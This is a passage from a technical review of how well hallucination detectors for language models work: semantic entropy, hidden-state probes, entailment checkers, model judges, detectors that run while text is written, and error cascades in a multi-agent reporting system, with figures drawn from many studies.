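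The equation supports the claim about measurement, but M's entropy could still correlate with its errors. In Chakrabarti's data, entropy and the variance term rise together when a fabrication begins. Entropy then falls by half within one token, while the spread of the gap takes three to five tokens to halve.

In long answers, one false claim often leads to another. Once a false statement is in the text, later statements can agree with it and with each other. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim (10,900 claims) than on the first in a run (2,858 claims). The comparison includes only unsupported claims, so it shows that the uncertainty signal is weaker on later errors but not how often detectors miss them.

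Token probabilities provide a more direct test, since grouping answers by meaning discards them. Pawar and colleagues examined questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was correct or wrong. They scored these questions by how evenly the model spread its probability over the most likely tokens and how much its confidence varied between samples. The median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets.

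The signal ranges from substantial to absent, depending on the dataset. Between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers looked more certain than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from a score with no information. The signal was strongest for precise details, such as a date with only the year wrong. On one set of finance and law questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini, the token score had an AUC of 0.75 over all questions, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy.

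The model's hidden states, the internal activity from which it computes its output probabilities, contain more information than the probabilities do, so the argument does not cover them. Cho and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the hidden states, on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA. The probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four models where semantic entropy reached 0.55 to 0.60. Shifting Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the direction the probe had found lowered the model's error rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the opposite way raised it to 61%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe had found something the model uses when it answers.

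These AUCs probably overstate what a deployed probe would achieve. The probes were trained on labelled data, which semantic entropy does not need, and they scored answers that the researchers supplied instead of answers the model wrote. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models, but not for the older GPT-2 models.

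Two other studies support this. Simhi and colleagues found that certainty-based methods did much worse on high-certainty errors than on errors in general, while a probe did only slightly worse. Kim and colleagues compared several uncertainty signals and found that those from internal states were best at detecting the errors that no rewording corrected. A later section covers probes that run while the model is writing.

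### Ghost and flickering errors

In the comparison of repeated and varying errors mentioned earlier, Darshan and colleagues took three answers to each question from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three contained the correct answer. They call the error a "ghost" if at least two of the answers agree and "flickering" if all three differ. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball three times, although the correct answer is football. Asked who composed "The Mission", the same model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, although the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

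A score based on disagreement between answers separated flickering errors, which vary between answers, from correct answers with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts, the errors the model repeats, the AUCs were 0.34 to 0.55. Much of this gap arises because agreement between answers both defines the groups and determines the score. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers by differences in their overall wording or meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

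Those scores compare the same three answers, so the researchers also tested detection using one answer at a time. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which begin with masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A detector can record when each answer token becomes fixed and how confident the model was beforehand. With this information alone, AUCs for ghosts rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all six comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only four.

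On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, LLaDA's mean confidence was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. Average confidence therefore didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the timing of confidence did.

The full detector for LLaDA combines these step-by-step signals with features of the question and agreement between answers. Its threshold keeps false alarms at or below 30%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

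| Dataset | Ghost share of errors | Recall, ghost | Recall, flickering | Ghost share of missed errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 77% | 58% | 92% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 70% | 63% | 85% | 85% |
| PopQA | 65% | 84% | 94% | 83% |

Overall recall was 66%, 69% and 88%, but nearly all the missed errors were ones the model repeated, so another check based on agreement would catch few of them. A 30% false alarm rate is also high for a product. If 10% of answers were wrong, a detector with that false alarm rate and 66% recall would flag many correct answers, and only about 20% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

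The share of ghosts depends on how strictly one decides whether two answers match. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to imply the other, LLaDA's share on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%. The share also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. Of these, 181 were ghosts for LLaDA and flickering for Dream, while only 17 were flickering for LLaDA and ghosts for Dream. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong titles.

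### Retraining a model to vary its answers

If repetition depends on the model, training might reduce it. Li and colleagues tried to make three small open models vary their answers more by fine-tuning them on questions paired with several wordings of the correct answer. This might help because rewording a fact the model has learned leaves the meaning unchanged, while varying a guess can change the answer.

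The researchers measured misses at a threshold that passes 80% of correct answers. The retraining reduced the miss rate of semantic entropy from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. These drops amount to about 44% and 26% of the errors that the detector had missed. Changing only the sampling settings, including a higher temperature, worked less well.

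The variety of the training answers may not explain all of the improvement. On NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question raised LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's AUC from 0.676 to 0.745, while fine-tuning on varied answers raised it only to 0.711. On TriviaQA, varied answers raised the AUC from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it slightly to 0.775.

Retraining can also make the model wrong more often. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69.3% to 60.8% after training on varied answers. Under the equal-spread model from the previous section, with 20% false alarms, its missed errors would rise from about 12% to about 14% of all questions, even though the detector became more sensitive. Li and colleagues also trained the model to prefer a varied set of correct answers over a repetitive one. This kept accuracy at 69.5% and raised the AUC to 0.816, which would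 reduce missed errors to about 10% of questions.

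## What do model judges and source-comparison checkers miss?

A detector that compares an answer with a document can catch an error even when the model repeats it on every attempt. These detectors have different weaknesses that depend on the passage they receive and how thoroughly they check the answer against it.

### How a checker decides whether a passage supports a claim

An *entailment classifier* is a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Given a passage and a claim, it returns a probability for each of three labels: entailment (the passage supports the claim), contradiction (the passage contradicts it), and neutral (the passage does neither). Some versions return only "supported" or "unsupported". Many of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so it is practical to run one on every claim.

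A model judge reads the same material in a prompt, along with instructions on what counts as an error, and writes a verdict, often with an explanation. It can consider a whole answer at once, and an operator can change what it looks for by editing the prompt.

Most entailment checkers test one claim at a time, so software must first split the answer into claims, and the split can hide an error. Suppose an answer states that sales rose 11% in Europe because of a new plant. If the software produces "sales rose 11% in Europe" and "the company opened a new plant", the source may support both claims but not the causal link between them.

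Checking a whole text at once can also cause false alarms. For their HalluPeer benchmark, Lin and colleagues inserted errors into peer reviews and asked several models to find them. When GPT-5.2 read whole reviews, it flagged 89% of those with an inserted error but also about 73% of those without one. When it read single sentences, it flagged 73% of the altered ones and about 16% of the unaltered ones. Both false alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

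The checker also needs the right passage. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges answers with and without the source passages. In one example, a user wanted to know what homeowners pay on average to build an extra storey, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. The judge found no error in three runs without the passages, but flagged the answer when it had them, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

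Access to the source affected accuracy more than the choice of judge did. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Accuracy varied little between judges in either condition, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

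Supplying more text did not always help. When Kumar and colleagues placed the source among ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Supplying only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source. The researchers work for a company, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they wrote down and tested met their own criteria. However, they directly measured the effect of showing the source, and that result does not depend on the theory behind those predictions.

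A checker can misjudge an answer even when it has the right passage. Small entailment models do well when an answer stays close to the wording of its source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests on such text, an entailment model found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for a model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was only 0.52.

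*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted research assistant, reports a similar gap for the entailment checker MiniCheck. On the RAGTruth collection, its AUC was 0.95 for question answering but 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks. The test covered only 120 responses, but an operator who had seen only the question-answering score would have greatly overestimated how well the checker performed on the other tasks.

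Model judges make mistakes on summaries as well. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. These figures include misses, false alarms and any mistakes by the annotator.

Errors in numbers and scope are easy to overlook because they may change only a word or two. Lin and colleagues found a real peer review that named the model as Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2. Another described a quantity as minimised when it had been maximised. A third turned a claim about three benchmarks into a claim about all the benchmarks.

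### Faults that the judge has no label for

A judge's instructions determine which faults it can report. One judge of an ordering agent, described in a later section, had no label for most of the agent's faults. Some faults are also hard for a model to name even when it is told that an error is present. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the type of error in sentences that contained one, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.66 for wrong numbers and 0.15 for exaggeration. A judge can flag an error without naming it correctly, so these scores are not detection rates.

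The loss of a qualification is easy to overlook. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, studied systems that turn conversations into stored memories. If a user says "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and the system stores that Alice was promoted, the memory keeps the central claim but presents hearsay as fact. The source does not support that memory, but a judge that looks only for the central claim will pass it.

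Kwon compared two model judges with a rule-based tool on 44 real stored memories, 20 of them faulty. The tool checks whether a memory has lost hedges, attributions, dates or negations.

| Detector | Recall, real memories | Precision, real memories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 91% |
| Rule-based tool | 95% | 73% |

The judges used the same rubric as the tool, so a label for the fault was not enough for them to find it. The ranking also depended on the wording. On 46 invented memories with phrasing chosen to be difficult, Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of the faults and the tool caught 58%. Both test sets are small, and Kwon developed the tool. Still, the results suggest that rules and judges can miss different errors.

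### Three levels of error in financial text

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* measures how misses increase as errors become less obvious. Its detector uses text patterns and word matching instead of a language model, so the results show the limits of comparing wording. The study divides errors in financial summaries into three levels:

- **Overt errors** are invented amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". The detector searches for currency markers next to numbers.
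- **Errors of magnitude** are invented figures without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". The detector extracts the figure and looks for it in the source.
- **Implicit claims** suggest a quantity without stating one, such as "revenue increased". The detector looks for such phrases and checks whether the key word, here "increased", appears in the source.

Two annotators independently labelled a validation set of 50 samples, with outputs from several models. The error rates below include only the cases where the annotators agreed, which excludes 8 cases at the overt level, 24 at the magnitude level and 40 at the implicit level. An agreement score of 1 means full agreement. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts.

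| Level | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | False alarm rate | Annotator agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overt | 1 of 88 | 1.1% | 0.2–6% | 13.0% | 0.88 |
| Magnitude | 34 of 73 | 46.6% | 36–58% | 3.8% | 0.66 |
| Implicit | 16 of 35 | 45.7% | 30–62% | 12.0% | 0.45 |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all cases as independent even though several models summarised the same texts. Excluding disagreements removes the most ambiguous cases, on which the detector might have done worse.

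The detector's rules explain some of the misses. If the source states that costs increased, an invented claim that revenue increased can pass because "increased" appears in both texts. When the source contains absolute figures, the detector flags an implicit claim only if it has also flagged a figure in the same summary, so a summary whose only error is an implicit claim always passes.

The 46.6% miss rate for errors of magnitude probably overstates how many faulty summaries a system would release if it withheld every summary flagged at any level. Of the 34 misses, 32 came from summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts. The study's two main fine-tuned models invented a currency amount in at least 90% of their summaries of such texts, so the overt check probably flagged many of the same summaries. If the system deleted only the flagged figures, the missed ones would remain.

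### What higher recall costs a reviewer

Lin and colleagues' 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained errors, show how much extra reading higher recall can require. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Detector | Reviews with errors flagged, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Flagged reviews to read per faulty one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 19.8 |
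| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 | 252 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 1.2 |

If a person needs 20 minutes to compare a flagged review with its paper, checking the trained detector's flags would take about 91 hours, and checking Claude's would take less than 7. The extra 84 hours would uncover three more faulty reviews, or one every 28 hours. That may be worthwhile if one false statement could decide whether a paper is accepted, but it is hardly worthwhile for a routine quality check.

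Twenty faulty reviews are too few to show precisely how much the extra work improves recall. Recall was 100% for the trained detector (95% interval 83% to 100%) and 85% for Claude (62% to 97%). The trained detector caught all three faulty reviews that Claude missed, but if the two were equally sensitive, three disagreements would still all favour the same detector a quarter of the time. The false alarm rates are much more certain because they are based on 1,141 sound reviews. They were 22.1% for the trained detector (20% to 25%) and 0.3% for Claude (0.1% to 0.8%).

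In a separate inspection, experts also found that most of a trained detector's flags were false alarms. They examined 200 consecutive flags from a larger set of 13,803 reviews and confirmed only 11 errors (5.5%). In some false alarms, the reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Lin and colleagues suggest screening reviews with the trained detector and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. A person who read all 272 flagged reviews carefully could find all 20 faulty ones. If Claude made the decision and its verdicts stayed the same, the combination would find the same 17 as Claude alone. Screening first would avoid running Claude on every review, but Claude would still miss the other three.

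### Why a second stage that filters flags cannot recover a miss

HaluGate is a detector for vLLM, open-source software that runs language models for other applications. It checks answers against material that the model obtained from tools, such as a database or a search. In vLLM's example, a tool reports that workers built the Eiffel Tower from 1887 to 1889 and that it is 330 metres tall, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate checks such an answer in three stages:

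1. A classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs a fact check. This avoids checking poems or computer code, for example. Its validation accuracy was 96.4%.
2. A token-level detector reads the tool results, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated.
3. An entailment classifier compares each marked passage with the tool results. It labels the passage as contradicted or unverifiable, or it removes the flag if the tool results support the passage.

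The token-level stage has an F1 score of 59%. According to vLLM, the stage misses nearly half of hallucinations, and one third of its flags are false. These figures fit a recall of about 53% and a precision of about 67%.

Like the second check in the midwifery assistant's audit, the entailment stage examines only what the first detector flagged. A perfect filter would remove all 26 false flags and keep all 53 true ones. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 53%, so the F1 score could not exceed 69%. A more realistic filter might remove 80% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones, leaving precision at about 91% and recall at about 50%.

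In general, the recall of the whole system is the product of the shares of errors that each stage passes on:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each stage receives only the errors that the previous stage passed on, so the system can't catch a larger share of errors than its weakest stage does. If the request classifier sends 96% of errors on for checking, the token-level stage flags 53% of those, and the filter keeps 95% of the true flags, overall recall is about 48%.

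An operator can raise recall by lowering the threshold of the token-level stage, so that it flags more errors, and relying on the filter to remove the additional false alarms. The operator could also run the entailment classifier on every claim, including those that the token-level stage passed, but this takes more computing time. Speed is a large part of HaluGate's appeal. vLLM reports a delay of 76 to 162 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4 as a judge.

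If the model answers without using a tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it can label a factual answer as unverified but cannot identify which parts are wrong.

### How the ranking changes with the task

A detector that performs best on one task can be close to useless on another. *OpenHalDet* tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models. None of the detectors is designed specifically to compare an answer with a source, but two use related methods. SelfCheck-NLI uses an entailment classifier to compare repeated answers, and self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true. The table shows AUCs on answers from Llama-3.1-8B for these two detectors and for PRISM and EigenScore, which read the model's internal activity.

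| Task | SelfCheck-NLI | Self-evaluation | PRISM | EigenScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Science | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Computer code | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Tool use | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
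| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

EigenScore has the highest AUC of all 16 detectors on computer code but does little better than chance on summaries and science. SelfCheck-NLI almost matches PRISM on mathematics but scores far below it on science. No detector has an AUC above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models.

A detector's accuracy also depends on which model writes the answers. SEP, a probe trained to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, had an AUC of 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.65 with Qwen3-8B. These comparisons favour detectors that learn from labelled data, because the training and test examples came from the same datasets. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, so some of the measured errors may be labelling mistakes.

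*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found a more basic failure when it compared six methods on 600 answers from small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three methods, including a model judge, gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so using their scores as intended would be worse than guessing. This may be partly because the share of wrong answers varied 37-fold among the three subject areas, and an AUC calculated over all areas together also reflects score differences between areas. The result may not apply to stronger judges, but an operator can check for the problem with a small labelled sample.

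### Languages other than English

Models make more factual errors in languages for which they have little training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors also get worse in these languages, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 25% in Urdu. The AUC of a probe that detects hallucinations from the models' internal activity fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.70, when it was trained separately in each language.

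That probe needs labelled examples in the language it will check. After training on English alone, its AUC in Urdu was about 0.52, close to guessing. Training on all five languages together brought it back to 0.67.

Even a modest fall in AUC can accompany a large increase in missed errors. Under the equal-spread model used earlier, with a 10% false-alarm rate, the fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.70 would lower sensitivity from about 46% to 29%. The share of wrong answers also rises, from 23% to about 75%. Missed errors would therefore increase from about 120 to 530 per 1,000 answers.

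Datta and colleagues tested probes and detectors that compare repeated answers, so their results do not show how well model judges work in these languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tests prompted models in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, but on an easier task. The models see both the original text and a version with an inserted error, and only have to name the type of error.

Detectors can also distort comparisons between languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained token-level detectors for 30 European languages on artificial errors and used them to estimate how often models hallucinate. For the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, the detectors found at least one hallucination in up to 60% of answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Models probably make more errors in Icelandic, but more false alarms in that language would produce the same pattern.

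## Does checking earlier leave fewer errors?

A detector with the same evidence and the same threshold misses the same errors whenever it runs. Suppose a detector scores each word of the bank assistant's answer using only the text up to that word. It gives the incorrect figure "4.25%" the same score while the model is writing as it does an hour later on a stored copy, so a score below the threshold lets the error through both times. When the detector does catch an error, flagging it earlier can keep the customer from reading it and save the computation needed to generate the rest of the answer.

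Checking earlier changes the number of errors left only if it also changes something else, such as the evidence available or what happens after an error is found. An early check may have less evidence than a late one, or it may have evidence that later steps destroy. An early correction can also change what the model writes next, and a flag may come too late for anyone to act on it.

### Probes that flag names and dates as the model writes

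The best-known inline detector for long answers comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. It looks for false *entities*, such as names, dates and citations. The researchers built it as follows:

1. A model answers thousands of prompts that call for many specific facts.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, picks out the entities in each answer and labels them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels count as hallucinated.
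3. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. For token i with hidden state hᵢ, it computes pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. The score of an entity is the highest pᵢ among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so an average over the whole phrase would dilute the signal.

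The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, counted by entity.

| Test | Detector | AUC | Recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Long factual answers | Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Long factual answers | Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
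| Long factual answers | LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | LoRA probe | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | LoRA probe | 0.98 | 95% |

On long answers, even the best probe misses more than a quarter of the labelled errors while flagging a tenth of the correct entities. The trivia result overstates how well probes work, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right on all five tries or wrong on all five.

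The probe is about as accurate on finished text as it is during generation. Obeso and colleagues also had one model read answers that another had written, and the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. An operator could therefore run such a probe after the answer is written, but this would require an extra pass through a model.

LoRA adapters also change the behavior of the model they are added to. Without a penalty for such changes, Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons against its original version, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities restored both scores and barely lowered the AUC.

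### Noisy labels and false relations

The 72% recall figure depends on the accuracy of the web-search labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In another check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. If a fifth of the entities in real answers were false, that false-alarm rate would mean almost 40% of the entities labelled hallucinated were correct.

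This noise could bias the measured recall in either direction. Some of the entities the probe passed may be correct but mislabelled as errors, which would make its true recall higher than 72%. But the labelling process never picked out the other 175 inserted errors as entities, so similar errors in the test answers would not count as misses. If the test answers contained the same share of unlabelled errors and the probe missed all of them, its recall would be about 58%.

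Many false statements contain no false entity. An answer might say that the US Senate never ratified a treaty because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and the senator are both real, so if the explanation is wrong, there is no invented name to flag. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues do not claim that the probe covers false relations. They also did not design it to find contradictions between an answer and its source documents, which is what an operator of a retrieval-based assistant most needs. The LoRA probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on mathematics problems, so it may detect more than the kinds of errors it was trained on.

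### Stopping at the first warning

Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that acts on the probe's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it stopped writing and declined to answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The counts below are for Llama-3.3-70B and follow from the reported attempt rates and accuracy.

| Per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
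| No probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Stop when the probe fires | 96 | 95 | 809 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Across all five models tested, it stopped 80% to 87% of wrong answers and 46% to 71% of correct ones. Under the equal-spread model used earlier, the Llama-3.3-70B rates correspond to an AUC of only about 0.72, so the probe was much weaker on these questions than on the trivia questions, even though both call for short answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

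Users would have received the same 191 answers if the system had let the model finish every answer and then discarded any with a token scoring above 0.5, so stopping early did not itself remove the errors.

### What later probes have achieved

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used two probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B. One finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 when the researchers supplied the claim boundaries. In live use, the first probe supplied the boundaries, and the model had since been trained further. Under those conditions, the two probes together caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct.

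If about a fifth of claims are false, that recall and precision imply a false alarm rate of 2% to 3%. Under the equal-spread model, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues would catch about 46% of errors at that rate. The newer system therefore looks somewhat better, though it still misses almost half of the errors, and the two studies used different models and labels.

Other results are in the same range. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports 68% recall and 72% precision on the tokens of false entities, but describes the test only briefly. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when locating each false token than when judging a whole response. The largest detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses only the text, and reached F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.69 at marking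 incorrect tokens in finished solutions to mathematics problems.

### How long does an error run before the alarm?

If a product displays words as the model writes them, the operator needs to know both the detector's recall and how much false text appears before the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats this as a *change-point problem*, a type of problem also found in factory quality control. A stream of measurements behaves one way until an unknown moment and another way afterwards. The detector must notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

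The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)])

Here xₜ is what the detector measures at token t, p₁ is the probability of that measurement in hallucinated text, and p₀ is its probability in correct text. Correct text lowers the total towards zero, and hallucinated text raises it. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. If the total started at zero, the threshold were 4 and each hallucinated token added 0.8, the alarm would sound at the fifth token.

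Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, of which 943 contained a hallucination. The detectors used features of the text, entailment scores and token probabilities, but not hidden states. The table shows results with thresholds set to give one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average.

| Detector | Share of errors caught | Average delay among those caught |
|---|---:|---:|
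| Logistic regression on single tokens | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The detector with the shortest delay caught the fewest errors. Averaging the delay over caught errors ignores the missed ones, so a detector that responds only to obvious cases can look good. Itkin therefore also calculated the delay with each miss counted as lasting until the end of the answer. By that measure the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

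Even when a detector catches a hallucination, it often does so too late. A run of hallucinated tokens in this collection lasts about 11 tokens on average, which is roughly the delay of the fastest detector. A system could keep many of the caught errors off the screen by holding back the latest 20 tokens or so, but this would not help with the 60% to 76% of errors that go undetected.

One false alarm per 100 correct tokens is also a high rate. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so a correct answer would trigger more than one false alarm on average. To limit false alarms to one correct answer in 100, an operator would need a per-token rate about 100 times lower, and the detector would then catch even fewer errors.

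Better timing rules would not help much, because each token carries too little usable evidence. No detector can have an average delay much below ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence per hallucinated token. With γ = 100 and Itkin's estimate of 3.5 for D, the limit is 1.3 tokens. The recurrent network's score extracts only 0.78 per token, which implies a delay of about 5.9 tokens even under ideal conditions. Rescaling the score does not change this, and adding a comparison with repeated answers did not reduce the delay. Itkin suggests that hidden states might reduce it, but did not test them.

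### The earliest checks have the least evidence

A probe can run before the model writes anything, using only the hidden states from the question. A system can then search for documents or send a difficult question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer. However, checking this early is less accurate. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe that read only the question with one that also read the answer, on four question sets and three models. The probe that also read the answer did better in all 12 combinations. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.87 with the question alone and 0.94 with the answer. Under the equal-spread model with a 10% false alarm rate, the earlier check would miss about 37% of errors and the later one about 18%.

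In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) found gaps of 0.5 to 11 AUC points on SQuAD, where answers are short passages from a text, and up to 14 points on HotpotQA, where questions involve multiple facts. Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a model answers a question correctly on half its attempts, no detector can tell from the question alone whether the next attempt will be correct.

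An early check helps a system decide how to answer, but it is a poor replacement for checking the answer itself.

### When one error leads to the next

Correcting an error early has a clearer advantage when later text builds on it. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for a scientist, it may go on to describe a childhood there. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models. In 128 of the 600 responses (21%), the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. Chakrabarti's semantic entropy results suggested that these later claims can also be harder to catch.

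Checking text as the model writes it could leave fewer errors than checking the finished text. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims that would lead to 50 more, and a detector catches 70% of each kind and its misses are independent. A check on the finished text deletes 105 of the 150 false claims and leaves 45. An inline check repairs 70 of the original claims before the model continues, so only 15 follow-on claims appear. It catches 70% of those too, leaving 34.5 false claims. If the detector caught only 50% of follow-on claims, the finished-text check would leave 55 false claims and the inline check would leave 37.5. The advantage disappears if the detector catches the same share of both kinds but always misses the follow-on claims of an error it has missed. At 70%, both checks then leave 45.

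Prasad and colleagues compared the two approaches most directly. When their probes flagged a claim, the model received a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. The system sampled 32 responses and used further probes to choose the best. In the inline condition, it inserted the chosen response into the answer and the model continued from there. In the other condition, it saved the response and left the rest of the answer unchanged. The researchers had also trained the model to handle such prompts, which by itself reduced its hallucinations by 10%.

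| Condition | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---:|
| Corrections saved separately | 31% |
| Corrections inserted as the model writes | 58% |

Better detection cannot explain this difference, because the probes caught a slightly smaller share of errors in the inline condition (56%) than in the other (61%). Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 points to changes in the text that followed a correction. The model's own retractions may have reduced its later errors in general, not only those that would have built on the first one. The model also made 7% fewer claims per answer, but that drop is too small to account for the whole effect.

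The evidence is good but comes from one model and one kind of task. The same grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, supplied the training labels and judged the results. A retraction counted as a success, even though it doesn't give the reader the fact. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the rest of the answer degenerate.

A similar problem occurs across the turns of a conversation. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a benchmark for models that discuss images, describes how earlier hallucinations in a dialogue bias later answers. A post-hoc check still counts as early for those later answers if it removes the false statement from the conversation history before the user's next question.

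### The hallucination snowball

The largest reported effect of timing comes from a chain of models. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a system of four *agents*, each a language model with its own role, to write financial reports:

1. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings.
2. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures.
3. The Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose.
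4. The Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent.

Each agent receives only the text from the agent before it. The Reviewer has no access to the filings, so it can approve a report that is consistent but wrong.

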